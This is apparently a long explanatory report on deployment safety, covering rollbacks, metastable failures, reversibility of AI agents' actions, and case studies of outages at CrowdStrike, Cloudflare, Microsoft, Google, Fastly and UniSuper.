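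Amazon therefore tests both the upgrade and the rollback by installing the new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then rolling it back. In one earlier test system, each service had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side and the errors appeared only in production. The DynamoDB team, quoted by Willison (2022), adds that the rolled-back state may differ from the state before the release, and that teams often forget to test the rolled-back state.

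When a change to Microsoft Teams caused a fault in September 2026, rolling it back stopped the damage but didn't repair it. The change had stored some messages with attachments in a format that stopped the affected channels from loading. Those messages were still in the wrong format after Microsoft withdrew the change, so Microsoft also had to update customers' software to handle them. THERS, a Japanese university organisation, reposted Microsoft's notice in *An issue has occurred where posts in specific Microsoft Teams channels cannot be loaded* (2026).

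### Outages that continue after the rollback

Sometimes a service doesn't recover even after a rollback has restored the old version and all its data is readable. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger overloads the system, and the overload creates enough extra work to keep itself going after the trigger is gone. The underlying cause is often a feature that normally makes the system faster or more reliable.

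The web shop's shorter database timeout could start a failure that continues after rollback. Suppose the database can answer 200 queries a second and normally gets 100, and the shop's servers resend an unanswered query up to twice. During a busy minute the database slows down, and many queries exceed the new limit and are sent again. If every query goes out three times, the database gets 300 a second and falls further behind, so more queries time out. An alarm then triggers a rollback to the old timeout, but 300 queries a second are still arriving, and the queue is now so long that they exceed the old limit too.

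Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

```
stable load = normal capacity ÷ (greatest growth in load × greatest loss of capacity)
```

Both factors in the brackets are multiples, and the second is 1 if the overload doesn't reduce capacity. The shop's stable load is 200 ÷ (3 × 1), or about 67 queries a second, so its normal load of 100 leaves it vulnerable. With unlimited retries, no load would be safe.

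A quick rollback can still prevent the failure. The shop has twice the capacity it normally needs, so if it restores the old timeout before repeated queries have doubled the load, the database catches up by itself. Once the load has doubled, the shop also has to break the cycle of retries, for example by turning customers away until fewer than 67 queries a second arrive, or by switching retries off.

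Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They found 21 of them by searching hundreds of public incident reports, and the other came from inside Twitter. The percentages below refer to the 21 public cases.

- Engineers' errors were among the triggers in about 45%. This includes faulty releases and latent defects, so it isn't the share that began with a release.
- Load spikes were a trigger in about 35%, according to the text. The paper's own table lists one in at least ten of the 21 cases, so this figure looks too low.
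- About 45% had more than one trigger.
- Retries kept more than half of the failures going.

Most of these failures lasted for hours, and one lasted more than three days. The researchers had to judge many cases from sparse descriptions and marked some as only plausible. Small failures rarely get a public report, so the study can't show how common this kind of failure is. However, such failures accounted for at least 4 of 15 major outages at AWS in a decade.

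In more than half of the cases, engineers recovered by cutting the load, often after first trying to undo the trigger. At Twitter, the trigger was the company's own test of how a service handled peak traffic. After the test ended, the service kept performing badly until engineers cut the load and restarted it. EC2's failed lease renewals in October 2025 seem to fit the same pattern, because they continued for about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

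Mathematical models and simulations may help operators predict when a service is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this, though on a simple example.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Restoring the old version of a program does not unsend an email the program has already sent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by whether anyone can undo them, with three classes besides actions that only read information. The idea comes from sagas, a 1987 database technique that breaks a long operation into steps and pairs each with another that compensates for it.

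| Class | What can be done afterwards | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Turning a setting on, then off again |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but another action makes the result acceptable | Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of a file, or settling a payment |

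Researchers disagree about how reversible a sent message is. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put messages that deliberately give content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete them. The content probably matters more than the type of action. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it contained another customer's address.

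Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. By this test, moving the web shop to smaller servers is reversible as long as the servers hold no data of their own. Changing the timeout setting is also reversible, although restoring it doesn't bring back the orders that failed in the meantime. Deleting the storage volumes is not reversible, because no complete record of their earlier state exists.

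The shop can change that by copying each volume before deleting it. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents, would make this a rule for every destructive action within the system's control. For actions that affect outside systems, such as sending an email, it would require a person's approval. Storing the copies costs money, which reduces the saving the agent was asked to find, but the shop could delete them after a few months.

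Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and somebody else then added to it. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. This is the stale-plan problem occurring during rollback, and a similar check prevents it. The system restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit.

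Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that AI agents can call. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the most severe class. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they are deliberately cautious because a tool's basic label reflects the most far-reaching thing it can do. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were more severe than the drafts.

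Zhai and colleagues suggest leaving irreversible steps until as late as possible, which gives people more time to change their minds. If the shop's owner cancels the agent's plan after the second step, the shop can still restore its old servers and timeout. After the third step, an "undo" button could restore only the servers and timeout. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary software, proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it can't reverse, so that the user doesn't assume everything is back as it was.

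## Changes sent everywhere at once

Many operators release software in stages, which can take days, but also have a faster route that delivers a change to every machine almost immediately. They built the fast route for changes that lose their value if delayed, such as a rule that blocks an attack already under way, data about new threats, a switch that turns off a broken feature, or an emergency fix. Other changes, such as a data file that a program rewrites and sends out every few minutes, end up on the fast route because nobody thinks of them as releases.

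### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a file that fooled its validator

CrowdStrike sells security software, including a program called the sensor that companies install on their computers to monitor for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its sensor. New versions of the program go through long internal testing and Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out data files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that sensors can recognise new attacks without new code. The certification tests use whichever data files are current at the time, so later files do not go through certification.

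In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and the early rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. Sensors tried to read a 21st value, reached into memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

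The rule had passed an automatic validator, which relied on the faulty definition and so also expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it had trusted the validator, a test of this type of rule in March, and earlier rules of the same type that had worked in production. None of those earlier rules used the 21st field. Rogers also relied too much on earlier successes when it lowered its risk rating after each successful phase.

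The crashes grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and caused Fortune 500 companies over $5 billion in direct losses, according to Maruf (2024), in *Microsoft’s massive Outlook and Teams outage has gone on for hours*. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to roughly 99% of its earlier level until about 29 July, ten days later. A canary would almost certainly have caught the fault, since a sensor with the new file crashed the next time Windows reported one of these communications.

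CrowdStrike now tests every new rule and releases it to one group of machines after another, waiting between groups to watch for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar error in a file should no longer crash the machine.

### Cloudflare, July 2019: a rule that used up the processors

Cloudflare runs a network that filters and speeds up traffic for many of the world's websites. Its fast route for sending out changes is a system called Quicksilver. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that Quicksilver handled about 350 changes a second, and that 99% of changes reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. Customers' changes, such as a new setting for their own site, also go through Quicksilver.

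Cloudflare also used it for the rules of its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests before they reach a customer's site. On 2 July an engineer deployed a rule containing a badly written search pattern. In simplified form, the pattern looked for anything, followed by anything, followed by an equals sign. Software searching for such a pattern may try every way of dividing the text between the two "anythings", so the number of steps can grow much faster than the length of the text. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, but with twenty letters after the equals sign it takes 555. On live traffic, the rule used up the processor capacity of Cloudflare's machines worldwide.

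A colleague had approved the rule, and it had passed the automatic tests. Those tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests but not how much processor time it used. Cloudflare had also planned to run the rule in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real requests without blocking any. This protects customers from a rule that blocks too much, but the rule still uses processor time.

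Cloudflare released software first to a location that only employees used, then to one serving some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations, and only then to the rest of the world. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks. In May, for instance, it sent out a rule to protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. But the procedure let any rule skip the stages, including the July rule, which was not an emergency.

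Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic in an outage that lasted 27 minutes. Engineers struggled to get into their own control panel because it relied on Cloudflare products that were down. Once they had access, they turned off the firewall worldwide, and traffic recovered within two minutes. A staged shutdown would have prolonged the outage, so operators have good reason to keep some switches that act everywhere at once. Cloudflare promised to release future firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks.

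### Cloudflare, November 2025: a file nobody released

That promise covered firewall rules but not the other kinds of data on the fast route. One was a file listing the traits that Cloudflare's bot detection, a machine-learning model, uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a program. Every five minutes, software built a new version from a database and sent it to every machine. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the file has to travel quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

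On 18 November engineers were changing access permissions on the database, one part at a time. On the parts they had updated, the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries. The file grew beyond the 200 traits that Cloudflare's traffic software would accept, and on machines running the newer version of that software, the program failed instead of rejecting the file. (Prince says that the file doubled in size and that Cloudflare normally used about 60 traits. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so at least one of these figures must be loose.)

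The permissions change went out in stages, but the file it corrupted bypassed them. The stages also made the diagnosis harder, because whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and everything had recovered by 17:06.

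### Cloudflare, December 2025: an off switch

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall had to inspect longer requests, so engineers began raising the limit through the staged route. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the longer requests. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so engineers turned it off through the fast route.

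Cloudflare used a "killswitch" built to disable a misbehaving rule. It had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that set, but the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software still tried to read the set's results and returned errors when it found none. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug had gone undetected for many years.

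The failure affected 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served and lasted 25 minutes. Staff had followed the standard procedure for the killswitch, but Cloudflare does not mention testing it for this use. After the November outage, the company had started work on staging such changes but had not finished.

| Outage | What went out | Gates it passed | Gate it bypassed | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
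| Cloudflare, July 2019 | A firewall rule | Peer approval and automatic tests | Staged exposure | 80% of traffic lost; 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A detection rule in a data file | Automatic validator | Staged exposure | Over $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file that software generated | None reported | Staged exposure | Most core traffic disrupted; about three hours |
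| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A switch that turned off a test tool | None reported | Staged exposure | 28% of traffic; 25 minutes |

Probably none of these four changes had to reach everyone at once. The 2019 rule was not urgent, the test tool could have stayed on in most places for another hour, and CrowdStrike has since decided its rules can go out in stages. The bot file had the strongest reason to go out quickly, but a ten-minute-old file would still have caught most bots.

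In each of the three Cloudflare outages, an automatic alert or test detected the trouble about three minutes after it began. If Cloudflare had first sent each change to 1% of its machines and waited even five minutes, it would probably have seen the errors in time to stop the rollout.

The web shop faces the same choice with the AI agent's plan for a shorter database timeout. If all ten servers read their settings from one shared file, the change bypasses the canary no matter how carefully the agent worded the plan. The shop has to build the rollout stages into the system that distributes the settings.

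### Code Orange: Fail Small

In December 2025 Cloudflare put this problem ahead of all other work, in a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare conceded in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had staged software releases carefully but not configuration changes, and that changes rarely need to reach the whole network almost instantly. It set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for putting configuration changes to all its production systems through the same monitored stages as software.

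Cloudflare reported finishing the programme in the same month as the report itself. The report describes an emergency drill held on 7 April, so the work seems to have run slightly past the deadline. It delivered four main things:

- **Staged configuration.** A new system called Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it automatically if they worsen. Teams can put any kind of configuration into it, including data files like November's and switches like December's.
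- **Safer failure.** If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old one, it usually lets traffic through without the feature that needed the file, unless reduced service would be worse than none.
- **Emergency access.** Engineers have backup ways to log in to 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using them in the April drill.
- **Written rules.** An AI reviewer checks all code against a set of engineering standards and asks for extra human review when it finds a violation. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the traffic software in November.

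Failing safely may matter as much as releasing changes in stages. Keeping the previous version when the new file failed would have prevented most of the damage in November, even with the bad file sent to every machine.

Cloudflare says the completed work would have avoided both 2025 outages. That is plausible, but engineers designed the work around those outages, so it doesn't show how the network will handle a different fault. Cloudflare also says that internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases", so some still do. In 2019 it also added stages for one kind of change and kept an emergency exception. The programme will achieve more than the 2019 change only if Snapstone covers the next risky kind of data before that data causes an outage.

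### Why some fixes can't wait

Rolling out a security fix in stages leaves the machines that don't have it yet open to attack. In November 2026 Microsoft's email and office services failed for about a day because of a defect introduced in July. Afterwards, Jason Henderson, who runs the core of those services, told staff that in a separate recent incident an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach everyone worldwide, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*. He wrote that for the most urgent security problems, Microsoft needs to detect the problem and safely deploy a fix worldwide within an hour.

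The two figures measure slightly different things. Henderson called the slow change a production fix, which may not have been a security fix, and set the one-hour goal only for the most urgent security problems. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Microsoft also has a separate one-hour target for resolving outages. But five to six days is at least 120 times as long as an hour, and only a little longer than an ordinary release at AWS, where the wait after the first machine alone takes an hour or more. So Microsoft can't reach its goal by running the usual stages slightly faster.

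Attackers have become faster because AI tools have made flaws cheaper to find. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* summarises a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which warned that the time from finding a flaw to having a working attack is shrinking fast. In November 2026, researchers at the company Calif reported a serious flaw in Java, which many banks use. According to Inc. Russia, they said that finding it with AI took one hour, building a working attack took two more, and the AI cost less than $200. There was no public confirmation that criminals had used the flaw on a large scale. But if criminals had found it first, a five-day rollout would have given them days to attack the last machines to be updated.

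Sometimes operators can't install a fix quickly enough. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that in October 2026, after researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. Operators who go offline accept an outage to avoid a possible break-in.

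### The patches and outages of November 2026

The number of fixes has grown along with the number of known flaws. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. For November, the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200, while myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) counted about 1,093. Jane Fraser, the head of Citigroup, said the volume of software changes was five to ten times the usual level.

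That increase alone would cause more outages. The firm in the earlier example makes 10,000 changes a year, which trigger 14 outages. If it makes five to ten times as many changes and each is as safe as before, it should expect 70 to 140 outages, and more if it also tests each change less. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests.

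Between 12 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). Many commentators blamed rushed patches. *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* (Singh) reports that Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, said the outages appeared to result from AI's effect on cybersecurity and the pressure to fix flaws immediately. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA made the same link.

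The organisations' public explanations are more varied. Microsoft's defect dated from July. The FAA reported a router problem during an upgrade of its communications network, which is a change but not a security patch. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, and neither mentioned a security flaw. The NSA's case fits the security-patch explanation best, since its network failed during scheduled maintenance and TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) mentions security patches there. A Cloud Security Alliance analysis, reported by Inc. Russia, found no public evidence that patches for AI-found flaws had caused all of these outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely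 behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

The patch rush may well have contributed to one or two of the outages, but the public evidence doesn't support blaming it for all of that week's outages. Commentators also tended to treat security patches and ordinary upgrades as the same thing. If ordinary upgrades caused most of the failures, slowing down security patches would not have prevented those failures.

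### Weighing a slow fix against an unstaged one

The choice depends on the flaw, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank has a patch with a 1% chance of breaking its payment system. An outage would cost $10 million, and a break-in would cost $200 million. A one-hour canary catches 80% of bad patches before they do serious damage, and a five-day rollout catches 95%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, assuming the bank is exposed for the whole wait.

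| How the bank releases the patch | Attackers are using the flaw (0.1% chance of a break-in each day) | No known attacks (0.001% chance each day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everywhere at once | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One-hour canary, then everywhere | about $28,000 | about $20,000 |
| Five-day rollout | about $1,005,000 | about $15,000 |

If attackers are using the flaw, the five-day rollout is by far the worst choice, because five days of exposure cost an expected $1 million (5 × 0.1% × $200 million). If nobody is using it, five days of exposure cost only $10,000, and the slow rollout is the best choice by a small margin. The one-hour canary beats sending the patch everywhere at once in both cases. The chance of a $200 million break-in would have to reach nearly 1% a day before an hour's wait cost as much as the outages it prevented.

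The bank therefore needs to know which flaws attackers are using. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, said attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. The true share must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and it may rise as AI makes attacks easier to build. Even so, the figure suggests that most patches can go through normal stages. A bank that rushes every patch takes the 1% risk of an outage each time, for little extra safety.

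All four changes that caused the outages in this section took the fast route by default, which is another reason not to let each team decide what counts as urgent. A better rule would make the short canary compulsory for every change and require a named person to approve any exception. Under that rule, the routine firewall change in 2019 would have waited five minutes unless someone had justified skipping the canary.

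If a canary for a security patch fails, restoring the old version reopens the flaw. The operator then needs some other protection while engineers correct the patch, such as blocking access to the vulnerable program from the internet. Cloudflare argues that the design of the systems around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch, and myITforum similarly advises containing what an organisation can't patch in time. But a blocking rule is also a change, so it needs at least a few minutes on a small share of traffic before it goes everywhere. Cloudflare's December outage began with an attempt to shield customers from the React flaw.

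## Changes that pass every stage and fail later

The changes in the previous section caused damage within minutes because they skipped the stages. Others pass every stage and cause damage days, weeks or months later, when every server has them. A more careful canary would not have caught most of these, because there was no harm to measure during the rollout.

### What a bake time can reveal

A stage can reveal a fault only if the time from installation to the fault's first harm is shorter than the stage's bake time. Extra traffic doesn't reveal a fault that appears later. For example, if the web shop's shorter database timeout fails only under the load of the December sales, it produces no errors in October however many requests the canary handles.

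Successive stages help a little, because the first servers keep running the new version while the others receive it. Suppose an operator updates 1% of servers on Monday, 10% on Tuesday, half on Wednesday and the rest on Thursday. If the program runs out of memory 36 hours after it starts, the first 1% crash on Tuesday night and the operator can stop the rollout. If it runs out after a week, every server already has the new version when the first ones crash, but the operator still gets a day's warning because the servers crash in the order they were updated. If the fault depends on a date, such as the expiry of a security certificate, all the servers fail together and the stages give no warning.

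Often the delay depends on an event that may or may not happen soon. If the event has a probability *p* of happening on any given day, the chance that a bake time of *T* days includes it at least once is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^T
```

An event that happens on one day in a thousand has a 0.7% chance of occurring during a week's wait. In the table, only the Azure Front Door fault appeared soon enough that a somewhat longer bake time is the obvious remedy.

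| Outage | What the fault needed before it did harm | Delay | Remedy most likely to have helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Three load conditions at once | More than three months | Load tests on newer servers; smaller failure zones |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Data that used the new code | 14 days | A feature flag, turned on gradually |
| Fastly, June 2021 | A particular customer setting | 27 days | Tests with many combinations of settings |
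| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Background processing | Probably minutes | A longer bake time |
| UniSuper's private cloud, May 2024 | The end of a fixed term | About a year | A preview showing the end date |

### Microsoft 365, November 2026: ordinary conditions that coincided

Microsoft 365's gateway servers handle incoming connections to its email and office services, including Exchange Online, which holds people's mailboxes. In July 2026 Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem. The update went out in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report.

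The update contained a defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use shared data while the others wait. If each request holds the lock for 10 microseconds, the server can handle at most 100,000 requests a second, however many processor cores it has. With more cores, more tasks wait for the same lock, and the waiting itself can use up processor time and memory. A newer, more powerful machine can therefore be affected more than an old one.

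Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the findings, explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the company's load tests missed the defect because they tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, and different traffic. The tests applied heavy load, but not to the kind of machines where the defect appeared. The staged rollout reached those machines but never put them under the load that exposed the defect.

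In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meetings service Teams had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Each was routine, and Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled all three together.

A fault can depend on a combination of conditions, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the defect makes a server fail when its load reaches 100 units. The ordinary load is 50, the daily peak multiplies it by 1.5, the arrival of Teams traffic multiplies it by 1.2, and losing 14% of the servers divides it by 0.86. All three together raise the load to about 105, but any two leave it at 90 or less.

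| Conditions | Load on each remaining server |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary hour | 50 |
| Daily peak | 75 |
| Peak, with 14% of servers missing | 87 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic | 90 |
| All three | 105 |

Suppose that Teams traffic moves on one weekday in 50, and that this much capacity is missing on one weekday in 20. If the two are independent, they coincide on one weekday in a thousand, or about once in four years. Three months of normal running would have about a 6% chance of revealing the fault. Microsoft would have to wait more than eleven years for a 95% chance.

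The final report corrects two details in the preliminary one. The preliminary report attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue on the previous day. According to IBTimes UK, the final report says Microsoft had taken those servers out of service as part of routine work to deploy the latest version of the software. Taking machines out of service to update them reduces capacity until the rollout ends, so one staged rollout helped to trigger a fault left by another. The preliminary report also said that more than 80% of the gateway servers were out of action, while the final report applies that figure to the servers in North America.

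The outage developed over most of a day. All times are UTC.

1. At 01:07 on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and the system moved them automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online also used.
2. Over the next 15 hours, individual servers failed in some regions.
3. At 16:20, as North American traffic peaked, the main outage began. Traffic from each failed server moved to the others, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding.
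4. At 19:20, engineers established that total traffic had not risen and that the load came from the missing servers.
5. At 07:20 on 13 November, they reversed the July change on part of the fleet.
6. At 16:10, the disruption ended, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

Step 2 was a warning, but a few failed servers among many are easy to dismiss. According to an internal memo reported by IBTimes UK, Lamanna said the component had seen "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. People who are used to occasional failures in a component have less reason to investigate the next one.

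The outage affected much more than email. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it disrupted hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community services in Britain's health service, some of which cancelled operations. The article also cites a loss estimate of about $7 billion from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, which is rough because it was made within days of the outage.

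### Why the rollback tools did not work

Lamanna said that Microsoft's usual tools, including rollback and feature flags, could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The gateway servers had presumably received many other changes since July, so restoring the June version would have removed those too. Engineers also had to work out which change was at fault. An automatic rollback usually undoes the latest release, which was harmless in this case.

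Microsoft's engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier connection-handling code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back, and they did this in groups. Earlier attempts to return servers to service without the correction had largely failed because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, much as in the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied.

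A switch to restore the old code might have shortened the outage, but only if the old code was still on the servers and the switch worked on a machine that had stopped responding. Testing under realistic conditions looks like the better remedy. Microsoft could have load-tested the newest machines with a mix of Teams and Exchange traffic. It could also have removed 14% of a test region's servers at its busiest hour to see how the system coped. Deliberately causing failures like this is called fault injection. Such tests can cause outages, as Twitter's test of peak traffic did, so operators try them first on a copy of the system or a small region.

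### Google Cloud, June 2025: code that nothing had run

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against rules on what each customer may do and how much they may use. According to Google's incident report, the company added code for a new kind of usage check on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. The new code ran only if someone added a policy that used it. Nobody did so during the rollout, so none of the stages tested the new code.

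On 12 June a new policy with some blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed wherever it read the policy, because its new code couldn't handle blank fields. The code had passed its staged rollout because the bug appeared only with a policy like this one, which looked safe by itself and bypassed the rollout.

Google had included an off switch for this part of the program. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had used the switch everywhere within forty. At Microsoft, engineers needed 15 hours from the start of the outage to reverse the July change on even part of the fleet. An off switch built in advance keeps an old change easy to undo. Recovery still took up to two hours and forty minutes in Google's largest affected region, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the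 database they read from.

Google concluded that a feature flag, turned on gradually and first for its own projects, would have caught the fault before it reached customers. This is probably right, but engineers would also have needed to test policies with missing or incorrect fields, because the new code would not have run in a region where the feature was on but no policies had been added. Such a test is a form of fault injection that takes a few minutes and puts no customer at risk.

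### Fastly, June 2021: a customer's valid setting

Fastly runs a network that delivers websites from servers near their readers. According to its public summary of its June 2021 outage, it began releasing software on 12 May with a bug that only a particular customer configuration could trigger. On 8 June, 27 days later, a customer made a valid change that triggered the bug, and 85% of the network began returning errors.

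Fastly noticed the outage within a minute, but its engineers took about another 39 minutes to find the setting responsible. They disabled it, and 95% of the network was working normally 49 minutes after the outage began. They began releasing a fix for the bug later that day.

The customer did nothing wrong, and no reviewer on the customer's side could have known about a bug in Fastly's software. Fastly would have had to wait at least 27 days before completing the release to catch the bug, and the next bug might be triggered only by a setting that nobody uses for a year.

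Fastly could instead have tested more combinations of settings. Thirty on-off settings have about a billion combinations, too many to test, but eight well-chosen combinations cover every pair of values, so a bug that needs two particular settings takes few tests to find. A bug that needs three or four takes more, and real settings usually have more than two values, which also adds tests. Running a new version against copies of customers' actual settings also helps, though it would have missed a combination that no customer had yet used.

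### Azure Front Door, October 2025: a crash after the health check

The Azure Front Door outage began at 15:45 UTC on 29 October 2025, and the rollback took more than six hours. In a notice to Microsoft 365 customers, *MO1181369* (2025), Microsoft gave the preliminary cause as "a problematic configuration change".

According to Microsoft's later review, customers had changed their settings while two versions of the management software were in use, and the combination produced data that the servers couldn't process correctly. Microsoft sent the data out in stages with a health check at each. The servers passed because they accepted the data and kept answering requests. They crashed later, when a background process worked through the data asynchronously, meaning that the program had put off this work while it did other things.

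By the time the servers crashed, the data had reached the whole network. It had also replaced the stored "last known good" configuration because it had passed every check. The copy that engineers would normally have restored therefore contained the same fault, which partly explains the slow rollback.

A longer bake time is an easy remedy. If the background work takes up to five minutes, a ten-minute wait at the first stage would reveal the crash while only a few servers had the data. The health check could also wait for the work to finish before reporting success, which is better than guessing how long it takes. Operators can wait until a configuration has run for a day before labelling it "good", and keep several older copies.

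### UniSuper, May 2024: a deletion set a year ahead

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. It ran some of its systems on a private cloud, a set of machines that Google reserved for it. Early in 2023, Google's staff set up this cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool applied a default term of one year, after which Google's systems would delete the cloud automatically. According to Google, nobody at the company knew about this default.

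The deletion happened on schedule. Google's systems warn customers before carrying out a deletion they requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so no warning went out. UniSuper's members couldn't log in to their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups that the deletion had not affected, some of them in another Google service.

Here *D* was exactly a year, so a bake time of 364 days would have revealed nothing. But the harm was certain from the first day, and anyone who had seen the end date would have understood that. A preview listing every value the tool was about to use, including defaults, would have shown the date. The operator could also have searched its records for deletions due in the coming month and asked each customer about them. Google withdrew the internal tool and checked its other private clouds for the same setting.

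The AI agent at the web shop could create a similar fault while trying to save money. Suppose it sets the shop's backups to expire after 90 days. The bill falls, every other measurement stays the same, and the setting does no harm until someone needs an older backup. A reviewer should therefore ask what each step of a plan will do later, as well as when it runs.

### How far a late fault spreads

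A late fault is usually on every server by the time it appears, but whether it causes failures everywhere at once depends on how far the trigger reaches. Google Cloud and Fastly both spread their services across many locations, but in each case the data that triggered the fault reached most or all of those locations almost immediately. Separate locations limit the damage only if the operator also sends such data to one location at a time.

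At Microsoft, load triggered the failure. The company divides its gateway servers into "capacity units" to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others, but IBTimes UK reports that a separate issue defeated these barriers. When North American capacity ran out, the network automatically redirected traffic to other regions and overloaded them too. Removing this redirection altogether would make smaller failures worse, because it protects users when a few servers break.

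Suppose a service has ten zones, each with 20% more capacity than it normally needs. If one zone fails, the other nine each take on 11% more traffic and stay within their limits. If two fail, the remaining eight would each have to take on 25% more, which exceeds their capacity, so they all fail. If each zone instead rejects traffic above its limit (load shedding), the eight together can serve 8 × 1.2 = 9.6 zones' worth of requests, and the service turns away 4% of requests instead of failing for everyone.

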